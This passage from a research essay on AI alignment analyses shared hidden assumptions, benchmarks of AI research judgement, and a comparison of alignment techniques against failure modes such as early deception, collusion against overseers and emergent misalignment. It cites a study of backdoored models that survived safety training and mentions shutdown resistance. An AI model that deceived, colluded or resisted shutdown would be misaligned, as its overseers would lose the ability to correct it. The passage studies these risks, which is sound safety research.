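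Many proof techniques *relativize*, which means that they work equally well whichever oracle the programs have. P and NP are equal with one oracle and different with another, so no relativizing technique can prove that they are different or that they are equal. Anyone who had tried ten relativizing techniques had therefore made something close to one attempt.

Because of the theorem, researchers also knew to look for a technique that stops working when programs have certain oracles. By 1990 they had one, and Adi Shamir used it to settle a different question, about which claims a powerful but untrusted prover can demonstrate to a weaker checker. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson described another limitation, shared by the newer methods, that also kept them from settling P versus NP.

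In *No-go theorems* (2021), Radin Dardashti examines similar results in physics. A no-go theorem shows that a goal conflicts with certain physical assumptions within a mathematical framework. Physicists can't tell from the conflict alone whether to give up the goal, an assumption or the framework, and Dardashti argues that they have often concluded more from such theorems than was justified. In 1967, for example, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time could combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way. Their proof assumed that all symmetries had a particular algebraic form. Physicists later developed supersymmetry, which uses a broader kind of algebra and so avoids the theorem's conclusion.

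Thornley's shutdown theorems are useful in the same way, because designers could try to remove each condition. But the setting of a proof may contain assumptions that its author didn't list as premises. Thorstad pointed out, for example, that nobody in Thornley's model asks the agent to shut down. Someone who checked only the listed conditions would probably miss this, because it is part of the setting.

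The method also needs a failure that someone can state precisely enough to prove, and few failed alignment attempts provide one. Even if a theorem covers it, the people who tried the proposal may have failed earlier for a more ordinary reason.

### Critics with a different background

The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that observations support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions. One of her examples is the chipped stones left by early humans, which fit two accounts of human evolution. Anthropologists who thought that men's hunting had driven human evolution saw the stones as hunting tools, while those who gave women's gathering the central role saw them as tools for digging up and preparing plants.

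If everyone in a community believes the same account, they may mistake an assumption behind it for part of the evidence. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities more than of individuals. To be objective, a community needs recognized places for criticism, some shared standards for judging it, and roughly equal intellectual authority among qualified members. It also has to change its beliefs in response to criticism.

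Biologists had a critic of this kind 14 years before Wade published the list. Maynard Smith thought that species seldom live in many small, isolated breeding groups. According to Hey, the ecologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards replied in 1964 that divided populations are normal among animals, citing salmon and trout that return to spawn in the stream where they hatched. Wynne-Edwards attributed the disagreement to the different experience of "a laboratory geneticist and a field ecologist". His criticism of this central premise appeared in the same journal discussion as Maynard Smith's model, but most biologists adopted the orthodox view anyway. By Longino's standard, they had a place for criticism but did not respond to it well enough.

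Alignment researchers have benefited from ideas developed outside their field. For example, voting theory helped them understand what training on pooled ratings does. Deliberately bringing in outsiders is harder. Refine was an attempt to do this, but it recruited from the communities whose thinking it was meant to avoid.

An outsider may also object to a premise that is true, or misunderstand what the premise is for. Somebody in the field then has to work out which objections are sound, and will probably use the field's own assumptions to do so. Critics from another discipline also share much of their wider culture with people in the field, so a linguist and an alignment researcher may both find it natural to think of an AI as a single agent with its own knowledge, goals and plans.

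### Writing the assumptions down

Intelligence agencies teach analysts to list their assumptions. In the *key assumptions check* described in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), analysts write down their current judgement and everything that must be true for it to hold, including what they had left unstated. They then ask why they believe each assumption and what could make it false. One of the primer's examples is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. Investigators looked for a lone white man in a white van, but there were two attackers, both Black, in a dark blue car. Listing their assumptions would have shown investigators how little evidence they had for the van.

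It is less clear how much such exercises help. A RAND study by Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce (2016) found that US intelligence agencies had made little systematic effort to evaluate their structured techniques. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) tested a related technique, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several competing hypotheses. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Those trained in the technique did not follow all its steps, the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. These results are a good reason not to take the benefits of assumption lists for granted, although the study did not test such lists.

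In engineering, the equivalent is a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It rests on four main claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest once it is in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. Critics can attack each claim separately, which is an advantage over a proposal simply to use debate.

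None of the four main claims addresses what the agent should do if the people it serves want different things. That is reasonable for an agent working inside one company. But someone who reused the argument for an AI that serves the public would also carry over the assumption of a single principal, and they would not learn this from the main claims.

A safety case can also fail because its authors already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, since the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

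### Asking AI systems

An AI system could read hundreds of alignment proposals and list the assumptions behind each one. This would take little effort, so the main question is whether the lists would be any good. The closest evidence comes from tests of research judgement.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers from two organizations to rate them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

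The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues drew scores from researchers who had rated the same proposals but had not discussed them with the original rater. These scores implied the same preference as the original rater's 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

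Other models scored as low as about 41%, and nearly all were within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' mistakes would matter if the models were used as critics. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the proposals, the models' estimates of the chance that a proposal would win changed by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. A critic with this habit would be poor at noticing that the question itself was wrong.

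However, the human ratings are also imperfect. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More importantly, the test rewards agreement with experts. If all ten researchers shared a false assumption, a model that correctly marked down every proposal relying on it would lose points. The low scores are therefore a reason to doubt that these models can stand in for expert reviewers, but they are weak evidence about whether models can find assumptions that experts have missed.

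*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limitation. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, and the benchmark compared them with papers that people published in 2026. Experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and they gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Most of these ideas were probably weak and not overlooked opportunities, but the experts might also have given low marks to an idea that rejected one of their own assumptions.

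Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, avoided some of this dependence on opinion by having an AI system attempt the proposed experiments, including those ranked last. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing. Three AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would, but not clearly more often than the first experiment each model wrote. So a model may be useful for listing many candidate assumptions, as long as people don't rely on its ranking.

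A more direct test would be to write a set of proposals that all depend on one hidden false assumption, and ask a model to find what they have in common. Researchers would know the right answer in advance, so they would not have to rely on expert taste. The test would still favour assumptions the researchers could think of. Models have also learned from the literature that people in the field read, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments converged on the methods that dominated that literature.

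### Assumptions that nobody questions

In the TASTE discussions, 23% of the disagreements between researchers came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Talking exposed these assumptions because the two researchers did not share them, and an expectation they both held would have given them nothing to discuss.

The methods above can reveal an assumption only if at least one model, a critic or the person doing the comparison does not take it for granted. Wade could see that the migrant pool was an assumption because he could imagine animals colonizing new habitats in another way. Houkes and Vaesen make a related point, that checking whether models agree "cannot confirm its own constraints". For example, physicists studying weights joined by springs on a frictionless surface might find the same behaviour however they vary the springs, but this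 gives them no more reason to believe that the surface is frictionless.

Nor can we easily estimate how many assumptions remain hidden. Software inspectors sometimes estimate the number of faults they have missed with a method from ecology. If one reviewer finds 8 assumptions, another finds 10, and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is

8 × 10 / 5 = 16

Suppose two reviewers have found 13 assumptions between them and, judging by the overlap between their lists, about three should remain. This estimate requires the reviewers to search independently and to have a fair chance of finding every assumption. Another 20 assumptions that neither could have noticed would not change the lists or the estimate. Two reviewers with the same training may also find the same obvious assumptions, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

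An experiment can reveal a shared assumption that nobody suspected, because the result doesn't depend on what the researchers believe. The beetles would have multiplied in the same way even if every biologist had accepted the migrant pool. Alignment researchers can run experiments on current systems, and some of the results may surprise them enough to make them reexamine their premises. But experiments can't yet test assumptions that will become false only when AI systems are more capable.

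## How much current alignment techniques overlap

In an October 2025 preprint, Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven general failure modes to see which failure modes would defeat several techniques at once. They knew of no earlier work devoted to the question. Their analysis relies on argument, with no new experiments, and they call it "highly exploratory and uncertain".

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

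Two of the techniques are human feedback and debate. The others are:

- *AI feedback*: a second AI rates a model's outputs against a written set of principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalization*: a weaker supervisor's judgements train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
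- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, developers train a stronger AI on the combined result, and the process repeats.
- *Scientist AI*: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions with stated uncertainty, but doesn't pursue goals in the world.

These are the failure modes:

- *Safety tax*: developers won't or can't pay the extra cost of the safe method.
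- *Capability jumps*: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- *Early deception*: systems start pretending to share people's goals early in their development.
- *Collusion*: AI systems that should check one another work together against their overseers.
- *Emergent misalignment*: training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
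- *Hard evaluation*: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- *Dangerous generalization*: what a system learns from alignment training leads it to behave badly in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique has the failure mode.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization |
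|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

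### How Dung and Mai judged the cells

The cost of human feedback is no obstacle, because companies already use it to make models more helpful and less offensive. AI feedback has the same advantage, and weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering are also cheap. Debate requires several rounds and a human judge, but developers might replace the judge with a trained model, so the cost of debate is unclear. Iterated amplification needs a person to split up every task, and a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

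Human feedback stops working when people can no longer tell whether an answer is right. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization could keep working if progress is gradual, but a large jump in capability might leave today's models too weak to supervise their successors. Dung and Mai doubt that people could judge a debate between superintelligent systems, any more than gorillas could judge one between humans. They expect representation engineering to work however capable the system is, because it acts on the circuits that produce a behaviour.

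A deceptive system could behave well during feedback so that training doesn't change its goals. It might also evade representation engineering, which developers apply only after the model has acquired its abilities. Debate gets a "no" for deception because of mathematical results in which honest strategies win, and Scientist AI gets a "no" because deception arguably requires an agent. Collusion is a problem mainly for techniques in which AIs supervise or argue with one another.

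Experiments have produced emergent misalignment in models trained on human feedback. Dung and Mai extend that finding to AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and debate because the training is similar. They think representation engineering could guard against emergent misalignment, since researchers have traced it to internal representations of "evil" personas. Every technique that relies on judging outputs has trouble if those outputs are hard to judge. Dangerous generalization affects every technique except Scientist AI, and representation engineering might teach a model to deceive more effectively.

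The evidence for these entries is very uneven. Some rest on experiments, while the "no" for debate under early deception rests on proofs with idealized assumptions and presumes that debate works as intended. A "yes" can mean anything from a small risk to a near certainty.

### Three techniques that count as little more than one

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have the same failure modes, and human feedback shares all of them except collusion, which leaves it with five. According to the table, a developer who uses all three techniques is therefore exposed to the same five conditions as one who uses human feedback alone. Dung and Mai attribute the similarity to how developers build current models, first training them on a huge amount of data and then fine-tuning them. All three techniques are forms of fine-tuning, and all three require evaluating a task to be easier than doing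 it.

Techniques with the same failure modes don't always fail together, however. Suppose there is a 20% chance of early deception, and if it happens, each of the three techniques has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If they never fail otherwise, each has a 10% chance of failure overall. The chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%. It would be 0.1% if their failures were independent and 10% if they were perfectly correlated.

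Dung and Mai also cite an experiment in which several techniques did fail together. Hubinger and colleagues studied a model with a "backdoor", which made it behave badly only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. They could not remove the backdoor even by combining human feedback, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to make it fail.

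### Where the text and the table disagree

Dung and Mai's table gives iterated amplification a "no" for early deception and collusion, but they write in their explanation that its AIs may be prone to both. The table marks capability growth as unclear for Scientist AI, but they conclude in the text that it is a failure mode. For representation engineering, the table and the explanation both include dangerous generalization, but the discussion section lists early deception as the only failure mode. The version they published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference has the same mismatches.

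These details affect Dung and Mai's advice. They call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these techniques have the fewest failure modes. Iterated amplification has two in the table, the same number as representation engineering, but four if the explanation is right. Dung and Mai also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, since each avoids most of the other's failure modes. The table lists dangerous generalization as a failure mode of both, but the discussion implies that representation engineering would avoid it.

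### Layered safeguards and common causes

AI companies increasingly rely on *defence in depth*, using several safeguards so that one can hold if another fails. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans for preventing misuse. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for a single event that defeats several safeguards, such as a flood that reaches every backup generator in a basement.

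Dung and Mai compare their ten safeguards, which each fail 10% of the time, with a single one that fails 1% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, which is vastly better than the single safeguard, but 10% if their failures are perfectly correlated, which is ten times worse.

There is a more realistic case in between. Suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 1% chance of being false, and all fail if it is. If it is true, each fails independently with probability q. Then

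P(all ten fail) = 0.01 + 0.99 × q¹⁰

For each safeguard to fail 10% of the time overall, q has to be about 0.091, which makes the second term less than one in ten billion. The chance that all ten fail together is therefore almost exactly 1%, a hundred million times higher than if they were independent. Two of these safeguards would fail together 1.8% of the time and three about 1.07%, so adding the other seven only lowers the risk from about 1.07% to 1%. The ten together protect no better than two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, or a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

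Someone comparing safeguards in pairs could easily miss this, because the correlation between any two is only about 0.09. Adding more safeguards of the same kind could never bring the risk below 1%. But adding one that failed half the time would cut the risk to 0.5%, if it didn't rely on the assumption and failed independently of the others. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different ways.

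### How climate scientists count their models

Climate scientists have a similar problem, but they can measure their models' errors. They often average the projections of many models in the hope that the errors will cancel out. However, modelling groups share ideas and even code, so their models may have similar errors. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models a collection of 24 was equivalent to.

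They compared each model's simulation of the average climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and temperature. At each point on the map, they calculated

error = (simulated value − observed value) / standard deviation of the observations

Each model therefore had a map of its errors for every quantity. Let r be the correlation between two models' maps, which is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. One of Pennell and Reichler's two methods is equivalent to

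effective number = M² / (sum of r² over all pairs)

where M is the number of models. The sum counts each pair in both orders and also pairs each model with itself. If no two models have correlated errors, the sum is M and the effective number is also M. If all the models have identical errors, the sum is M² and the effective number is 1. With 24 models and a correlation of 0.5 between every two, it would be about 3.6.

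Pennell and Reichler first removed the error pattern the models shared, to see how similar they were in other ways. The 24 models then counted as about 7.5 by the method above and 9 by the other. With the shared error left in, the method above gave only three to four. This lower figure is more relevant to framing assumptions, because an error shared by every model is the closest equivalent of a false premise shared by every proposal.

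Models that came from the same research centre or shared code had the most similar errors, but removing six of these near-duplicates raised the effective number by less than 10%. Most of the overlap therefore came from similarities across the whole collection. Similarly, Knight and Leveson's programmers made related mistakes even though they worked on opposite sides of the country.

The effective number of independent climate models depends on the climate quantity, and Pennell and Reichler's estimates ranged from about 3 to 15. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) explains that models should agree about processes that observations have already settled, so independence is useful only where the evidence leaves room for doubt. Two models can also produce similar results through different mechanisms. Still, ignoring dependence can make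 results worse. The paper cites a study in which choosing models only for their individual performance could give a worse average than choosing them at random.

Another approach is to count by origin. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, 2023) traces 167 models back to 12 main families. Counting this way requires a record of who borrowed from whom, but no measurements of error.

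### An effective number for alignment techniques

Dung and Mai's seven techniques fall into roughly three families by origin. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering all fit easily into the usual way of training models. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment together, and some researchers regard debate as a form of amplification. Scientist AI, the only member of the third family, needs a new design. But origin is an unreliable guide to how these techniques fail, because representation engineering's row in the table is very different from those of the other three techniques in its family.

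We can also apply Pennell and Reichler's formula to the table. If we score "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and "unclear" as one half, then calculate the correlations between rows, the seven techniques count as about 2.6 independent ones.

This number is much less reliable than the climate figures. Scientist AI and human feedback have a correlation of about −0.8, because each works under most of the conditions where the other fails. That is ideal for a pair of safeguards, but the formula squares the correlation, so it treats this as overlap. Counting negative correlations as zero raises the number from 2.6 to 4.0. The formula also gives every column the same weight, although one condition may be far more likely than another. Splitting one failure mode into two would also change the result.

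The larger problem is that the table records two people's judgements, many of them about systems that don't exist yet, whereas Pennell and Reichler compared their models with observations. If Dung and Mai are wrong about how deception works, they may be wrong about a whole column. Researchers could get better data by building a varied set of models with known faults, applying every technique to each model, and recording which techniques fail on the same ones. Even then, the data would cover only the faults the researchers had thought to include.

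### Missing columns

None of the seven columns is one of the four framing assumptions. Dangerous generalization comes closest, since a change in a system's concepts may make it generalize badly, but a system can also generalize badly when its concepts stay the same. Dung and Mai mention that representation engineering might fail if safety-relevant behaviour has no stable internal representation. This is close to the assumption of fixed concepts, but they don't give it a column or check whether other techniques depend on something similar.

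Many alignment techniques probably depend on shared concepts. Human feedback does, and so does debate, because the debaters and their judge have to mean the same thing by the same words. Even Scientist AI, which has the fewest failure modes in the table, has to translate what it knows into terms that people understand. A column for changing concepts might therefore have a "yes" in most rows, including those for debate and representation engineering, which Dung and Mai want to combine.

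Several techniques also rely on there being a single principal. Human feedback and debate both assume one, AI feedback follows one set of principles, and iterated amplification has one supervisor. Scientist AI depends on this assumption less, because people who want different things can still use the same accurate forecast.

The other two assumptions would probably add less overlap. Representation engineering, for instance, doesn't require a model to maximize expected utility. Dung and Mai had a reason to leave out the assumption of a single principal. They were asking what would prevent catastrophic harm, which people with very different values all want to avoid. The table may therefore understate how much the techniques overlap as ways of making AI do what people want, but understate it less as ways of preventing catastrophic harm.

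Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and other measures that limit harm from a system whose alignment has failed. They think these measures are promising additions because of how much they differ from the seven techniques. A developer's full set of safeguards could therefore be more varied than the techniques in the table.

### Choosing techniques because they differ

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) calls for combining deliberately different approaches and uses the immune system as one model. The body has many types of immune cell and a wide range of antibodies, each suited to different threats, so a germ that gets past one defense may not get past another. The immune system also learns from new infections and restrains cells that would attack the body. The paper acknowledges that such analogies have limits.

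One limit of the immune system analogy is that an immune system learns by surviving infections, while developers can't count on surviving a catastrophic alignment failure. The analogy also illustrates how varied defences can fail together. *Towards Integrated Alignment* describes how helper T cells coordinate the rest of the immune response. HIV infects and destroys these cells, which weakens many different defences at once. A system that coordinates several alignment techniques could be a similar point of common failure.

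Dung and Mai choose techniques by their failure modes, which is more specific than calling for variety. But the techniques that are easiest to combine, because they fit how companies already train models, include the three that are most alike. Nobody has shown that debate works within the usual training process, and finding out whether Scientist AI can be combined with that process would take substantial research. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might pay for safer but less competitive designs that private companies avoid. They also see value in keeping some techniques in reserve. For example, if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem, developers could switch to training agents with POST, as long as somebody had already made it usable.

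## How much evidence a run of failures carries

Failed attempts can overlap, just as safeguards can, and we learn less from their failures when they do. To work out how much less, we need to distinguish two explanations: the problem may be intractable, or everyone who tried may have relied on the same false assumption.

### A model with one shared assumption

Suppose a problem is tractable with probability t. If it is tractable, the assumption that all the attempts share is sound with probability a. If both are true, each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. Otherwise, all the attempts fail.

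Even if the problem is tractable, n attempts can all fail in two ways. The assumption may be false, or it may be sound and every attempt may be unlucky. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(all n fail | tractable) = (1 − a) + a(1 − s)ⁿ

If the problem is intractable, the attempts are certain to fail. Bayes' rule then says how to update the odds of tractability, which are the probability that the problem is tractable divided by the probability that it isn't:

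odds after = odds before × [(1 − a) + a(1 − s)ⁿ]

Suppose t = 0.5, a = 0.6 and s = 0.2. Nobody has measured these quantities for alignment, so the numbers only illustrate how the model behaves. The odds start at 1. After ten failures, (1 − s)ⁿ is 0.107, so the odds are 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.107 = 0.464. That is a probability of 0.464 / 1.464, or about 0.32.

An observer who overlooked the shared assumption would give each attempt a separate 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 chance of success in a tractable world, and would multiply the odds by 0.88 after each failure. The two calculations agree about a single failure and then move apart:

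| Failures | Tractability, with a shared assumption | Tractability, if treated as independent | Equivalent number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 7.2 |

The last column shows how many independent failures would have moved the odds as far:

equivalent number = log[(1 − a) + a(1 − s)ⁿ] / log(1 − as)

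As n grows, a(1 − s)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the odds approach 0.4. The probability of tractability therefore never falls below about 0.286, and no number of failures provides more evidence than about 7.2 independent ones. The first five failures provide almost as much evidence as five independent ones, but failures 11 to 30 together add little more than one independent failure would. If AI agents made thousands of further attempts within the same framing and all of them failed, we would learn almost nothing more about whether the problem is tractable.

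It doesn't matter how finely we divide the work into attempts. One attempt with a 20% chance of success is equivalent to two independent attempts with a 10.6% chance each, because the chance that both fail is still 80%.

### Where to try next

Failures also change how promising each kind of new attempt is. After ten of them, the chance that the assumption is sound, if the problem is tractable, has dropped from 0.6 to 0.064 / 0.464, or about 0.14. An eleventh attempt that relies on it succeeds with probability

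0.317 × 0.139 × 0.2 = 0.9%

Now suppose someone finds a different assumption that is just as likely to be sound as the old one was at the start, and whose soundness doesn't depend on the old one's. An attempt that relies on the new assumption succeeds with probability

0.317 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 3.8%

This is about four times as likely. It is still less than the 6% chance the first attempt had, because the ten failures have made the whole problem look harder.

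Spreading the original attempts across two unrelated assumptions would also have made them more informative. Five failures under each would have lowered the probability of tractability to 0.26, about as much as eight independent failures would.

In practice, two assumptions are usually related. They may be rivals, so that exactly one is sound if the problem is tractable. Given tractability, the probability that the new assumption is sound starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.86 after ten failures under the old one. Allowing for the possibility that the problem is intractable, an attempt using the new assumption now has a 5.5% chance of success, up from 4% before any failures. Alternatively, both assumptions may rest on a deeper one that nobody has noticed, in which case the new attempt is less promising than it looks.

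### When the discount is too generous

An assumption that everybody makes may be unavoidable. If every possible solution needs it, the problem is intractable whenever the assumption is false. In the model, a is then 1 and each failure counts in full, multiplying the odds of tractability by 0.8. If the probability of tractability starts at 0.5, ten failures lower it to 0.10 and thirty to about 0.001.

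So a is the chance that the assumption is true if the problem is tractable, which can differ from the overall chance that it is true. An assumption that is hard to do without has a high a even if people doubt it. At a = 0.95, ten failures count as about nine.

The assumptions behind alignment proposals differ in how easily a designer can give them up. A designer can drop Completeness, as Thornley does, so failures that depend on expected-utility maximization should count for less. It is harder to imagine an AI that reliably avoids harming people after it has lost anything that corresponds to the concept of harm, so failures to keep an AI's concepts stable probably come closer to counting in full.

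The model also treats an assumption as either sound or false, while most assumptions in alignment are approximations. Suppose each attempt still has a 5% chance of success, instead of none, when the assumption is poor. The probability of tractability then falls to 0.23 after ten failures and 0.08 after thirty. It no longer has a floor, although it still falls more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. The Cartesian boundary is such an approximation, so a long run of failures among proposals that rely on it would eventually be discouraging.

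### Finding out why an attempt failed

So far the observer knows only that the attempts failed. Knowing why can matter more than how many there were.

Suppose seven of the ten attempts ended because their funding ran out. They would have ended that way whether or not the assumption was sound or the problem was tractable, so they are not evidence about either. Counting only the other three puts the probability that the problem is tractable at 0.41 instead of 0.32.

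Suppose all ten teams did competent work, and someone then shows that the assumption was false. If that discovery isn't itself evidence about whether the problem is tractable, the probability that it is tractable goes back to 0.5, because the attempts would have failed either way. If someone shows instead that the assumption was sound, the probability drops to 0.10. One reliable diagnosis can therefore change the probability more than the ten failures did.

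But people can easily fit a diagnosis to what they already think of an assumption, blaming each failure on the team if they like the assumption and on the assumption itself if they don't.

### Which premise to blame

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1906. An experiment always tests a hypothesis together with everything else the experimenter took for granted, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Hey quotes an example that Duhem gave later, about an experimenter such as Louis Pasteur who expects an injection to kill rabbits. If one injected rabbit survives, the hypothesis may be wrong, but the rabbit may have been unusually resistant, or somebody may have given the injection badly. Duhem thought that scientists have to settle such questions by "good sense", and that they can reasonably disagree for a long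 time before one side gives up.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that probability theory can do much to settle which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. The main example is the moon, which astronomers had observed gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers treated the result as a triumph. In the mid-nineteenth century, John Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observation. But the prediction also relied on the auxiliary assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to change the Earth's rotation noticeably, and astronomers gave up that assumption rather than the theory.

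Call the theory T and the auxiliary assumption H. Let r be the share of the probability of T's rivals that belongs to theories which would explain the observation without giving up H. Dorling's formulas are then equivalent to

odds of T after = odds of T before / (1 + r × odds of H before)

odds of H after = r × P(T is false) × odds of H before

where P(T is false) is the probability before the observation. Dorling estimated that a typical astronomer of the time would have given T a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.6, and that r was about 2%. The odds of T then fall from 9 to 8.74, so its probability goes from 0.9 to 0.897. The odds of H fall from 1.5 to 0.003, a 500-fold drop.

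Newton's theory survived mainly because its rivals could hardly explain the moon's motion either. Dorling shows that its higher starting probability mattered less. Even if T starts at 0.6 and H at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56, while H falls to 0.067.

Tractability has no such protection. The only alternative is that the problem is intractable, in which case every attempt will fail whether or not the shared assumption is sound, so r is 1. If T now stands for tractability and H for the shared assumption, Dorling's first formula gives odds of 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4, which is the limit that the model approaches after many failures. The probability of the shared assumption also falls, ending at 0.43 if it began at 0.6 whether or not the problem was tractable.

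How far a run of failures counts against the shared assumption, rather than against the problem being tractable, depends heavily on the observer's starting beliefs. After a very long run of failures, someone who began 90% sure that the problem was tractable is still 78% sure, and now gives the assumption only a 13% chance of being sound. Someone who began at 10% ends at 4%, and still gives the assumption a 57% chance. Both have updated correctly. The optimist will want to change the framing, while the pessimist will see little wrong with it and little point in trying again.

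This result is useful, but it also shows a weakness in the Bayesian treatment, because deciding which hypothesis to blame now depends partly on where the starting probabilities come from. Dorling replied that the conclusion about the moon holds for a wide range of starting probabilities. If H starts as high as 0.99, for instance, T still ends at 0.75 and H at about 0.17. Conclusions about alignment are much more sensitive to these choices, as the optimist and the pessimist show.

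Hey has a different objection, which is that the calculation explains why it was reasonable to give up one assumption once somebody had picked it out, but not why they suspected that assumption rather than another. A scientist who suspected something else could have run the same calculation on it. Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods for analysing scientific reasoning, is also unenthusiastic about Dorling's solution as history, and doubts that it would have impressed the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Hey's objection is the more serious one for alignment, because the model can be used to divide the blame between tractability and an assumption that somebody has already named, but not to find that assumption.

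### Does evidence have to be independent?

Philosophers have argued about a closely related question, which is how far different pieces of evidence for a hypothesis need to be independent before they add up. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two things that people call independence. Evidence has *ontic independence* if it comes from methods that rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. *Conditional probabilistic independence* concerns the probabilities instead. Each piece of evidence has to support the hypothesis H, and

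P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

The same equation must also hold if H is false. Stegenga and Menon prove that two pieces of evidence meeting these conditions always support H more strongly together than either does alone.

Ontic independence gives no such guarantee. In one of Stegenga and Menon's examples, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, California. The killer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the others. Either clue alone therefore raises the chance that the killer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower that chance to 33%, even though the tests for hair and blood share no important assumptions. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived,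 but it shows why comparing the designs of two alignment proposals can't settle how much evidence their failures provide together.

Attempts that share an assumption violate the equation less severely. In a tractable world, two such attempts both fail with probability 0.784, slightly more than the 0.774 expected if they were independent. The second failure still lowers the probability of tractability, but by less than the first. Conditional independence is sufficient but not necessary for evidence to add up.

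Stegenga and Menon also point out that all real evidence shares some background theory, and that this does no harm if the theory is well established. In the model, a is then close to 1.

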